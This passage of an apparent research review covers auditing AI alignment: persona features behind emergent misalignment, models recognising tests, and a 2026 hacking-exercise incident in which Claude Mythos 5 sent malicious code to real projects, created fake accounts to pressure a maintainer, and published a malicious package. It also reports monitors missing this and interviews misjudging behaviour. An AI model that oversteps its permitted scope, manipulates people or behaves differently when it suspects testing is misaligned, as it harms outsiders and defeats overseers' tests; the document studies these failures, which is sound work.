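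Internal inspection has worked better when researchers can compare a model before and after a change in training. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on code with hidden security flaws, gave harmful answers across a range of questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to explain the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

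These OpenAI researchers first showed that the effect also occurs with training data other than code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on incorrect answers. All the copies became broadly misaligned. One trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Copies trained on correct answers did not change in this way.

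The researchers then compared the activations of GPT-4o and its misaligned copies on 44 test questions. Their sparse autoencoder had 2.1 million features. For each feature i, they computed the change in its average activation:

Δᵢ = (average after fine-tuning) − (average before fine-tuning)

They kept the 1,000 features that had increased most and tested whether these affected behaviour. If h is the list of activations at the middle layer and dᵢ is the direction of feature i, steering replaces h with

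h′ = h + α·dᵢ

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. The researchers looked for features that made the original GPT-4o misbehave when strengthened and made the misaligned copies behave better when weakened. They found ten. The most powerful was active in all the misaligned models they examined, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature after the texts that activated it most.

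This explains why such different training data had the same effect. Bad advice on cars and insecure code both fit a malicious character, and strengthening that character makes a model more likely to produce them in training and to behave badly elsewhere. There is some independent support from reasoning models. After training that rewarded incorrect answers, their written reasoning sometimes mentioned such a character, including a "bad boy persona".

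The feature also distinguished misaligned models from normal ones, sometimes before the models' answers showed a problem. In models trained on insecure code, further training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in normal models and lowered the rate in misaligned models almost to its original level. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found many stories about villains and domination. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' suspicion that models learn some bad behaviour from fiction, although the models may not have learned the features from these texts.

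Wang and colleagues had advantages that the investigators in AuditBench and CHIVE lacked. They already knew which models misbehaved, they had the original model for comparison, and they could test each explanation by changing the activations. Access to the original model may matter a great deal. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an experiment by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared activations from before and after fine-tuning. That agent identified the subject of the training data significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

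### When a model recognises a test

Output inspection assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. A model that recognises the test may behave better for that reason, and its outputs then look like those of a model that always behaves well. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark, which is a possible sign of this. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The rate was highest in some of the scenarios that matter most for safety, such as those about resisting shutdown.

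A serious incident in July 2026 gave researchers an unusual chance to compare test results with real behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing models' hacking skills with exercises that required them to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The models also had access to the real internet. UK AISI found 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs involved Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

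Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out how common this behaviour was (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
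| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 appear far safer, but they also considered much more often whether the exercise might be a test of alignment (behaving as intended). Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Some of the improvement may be real, but these results don't show how much.

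Recognising a test can also make the results overstate the danger, because a model that thinks its targets are simulated may do things that it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which makes its 32% figure hard to interpret. The researchers still advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model called its surroundings simulated. In the real incident, Mythos 5 had also described its targets as simulated.

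When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, the main reason they gave in their written reasoning was a practical obstacle. GPT-5.5's 0% rate may therefore partly reflect a lack of opportunity or skill.

### Asking the model what it would do

Asking a model direct questions was not a reliable substitute for watching it act. Järviniemi and colleagues reconstructed the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, when the model was working from a summary of its earlier progress. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue in a simulation.

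With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested this way often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

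Many audits include interviews of this kind because they are quick and easy to interpret. In this case, an interview would have shown that the model could recognise the harm, but it would have been misleading about how the model would act. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not check this without access to the training details.

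### What the pre-release audits missed

Anthropic's own tests had the same weakness. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four other incidents in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

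Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. They had found milder forms of the same two problems: recklessness in pursuit of a task, and reasoning biased towards conclusions that let the model continue. But no audit had included an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and had no solution within the permitted scope. The company has since added such an exercise, which covers this kind of failure but may not cover new kinds.

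The later investigation shows that short tests might have missed the bias, because the model's judgement would have looked quite good on isolated pieces of evidence. Anthropic gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its steps.

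Reminders had a similar weakness. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the last message before a harmful step restated which systems were in scope, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the step. A test that gives an instruction and checks the next action would overestimate how well the model follows it during a long task.

Even finding the incidents in Anthropic's records was difficult. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the four but missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others of similar or greater severity.

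Anthropic looked for a cause in its models' training, going back to the Claude 4 series. It found examples of biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it identified no single source. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the bias in a separate test. This may explain part of the improvement in newer models, but it does not show where the bias came from.

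### Internal tools in use

Inspecting a model's internals could help when its outputs and written reasoning are misleading, and Anthropic tried this on the incidents. It used its natural-language autoencoder and a tool that compares activations with those that usually precede a given word. The results weakly suggested that Mythos 5's stated confidence did not always match its internal state. Anthropic still relied most on the model's written reasoning and answers to questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Anthropic also warns that the autoencoder's descriptions can be false.

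Written reasoning may become less useful for inspection. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after it has acted. These would have missed the Mythos 5 package incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught such behaviour.

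Lindsey's update, published on 3 December 2026, describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities in response. The team had long aimed to explain neural networks completely, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring activations and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.
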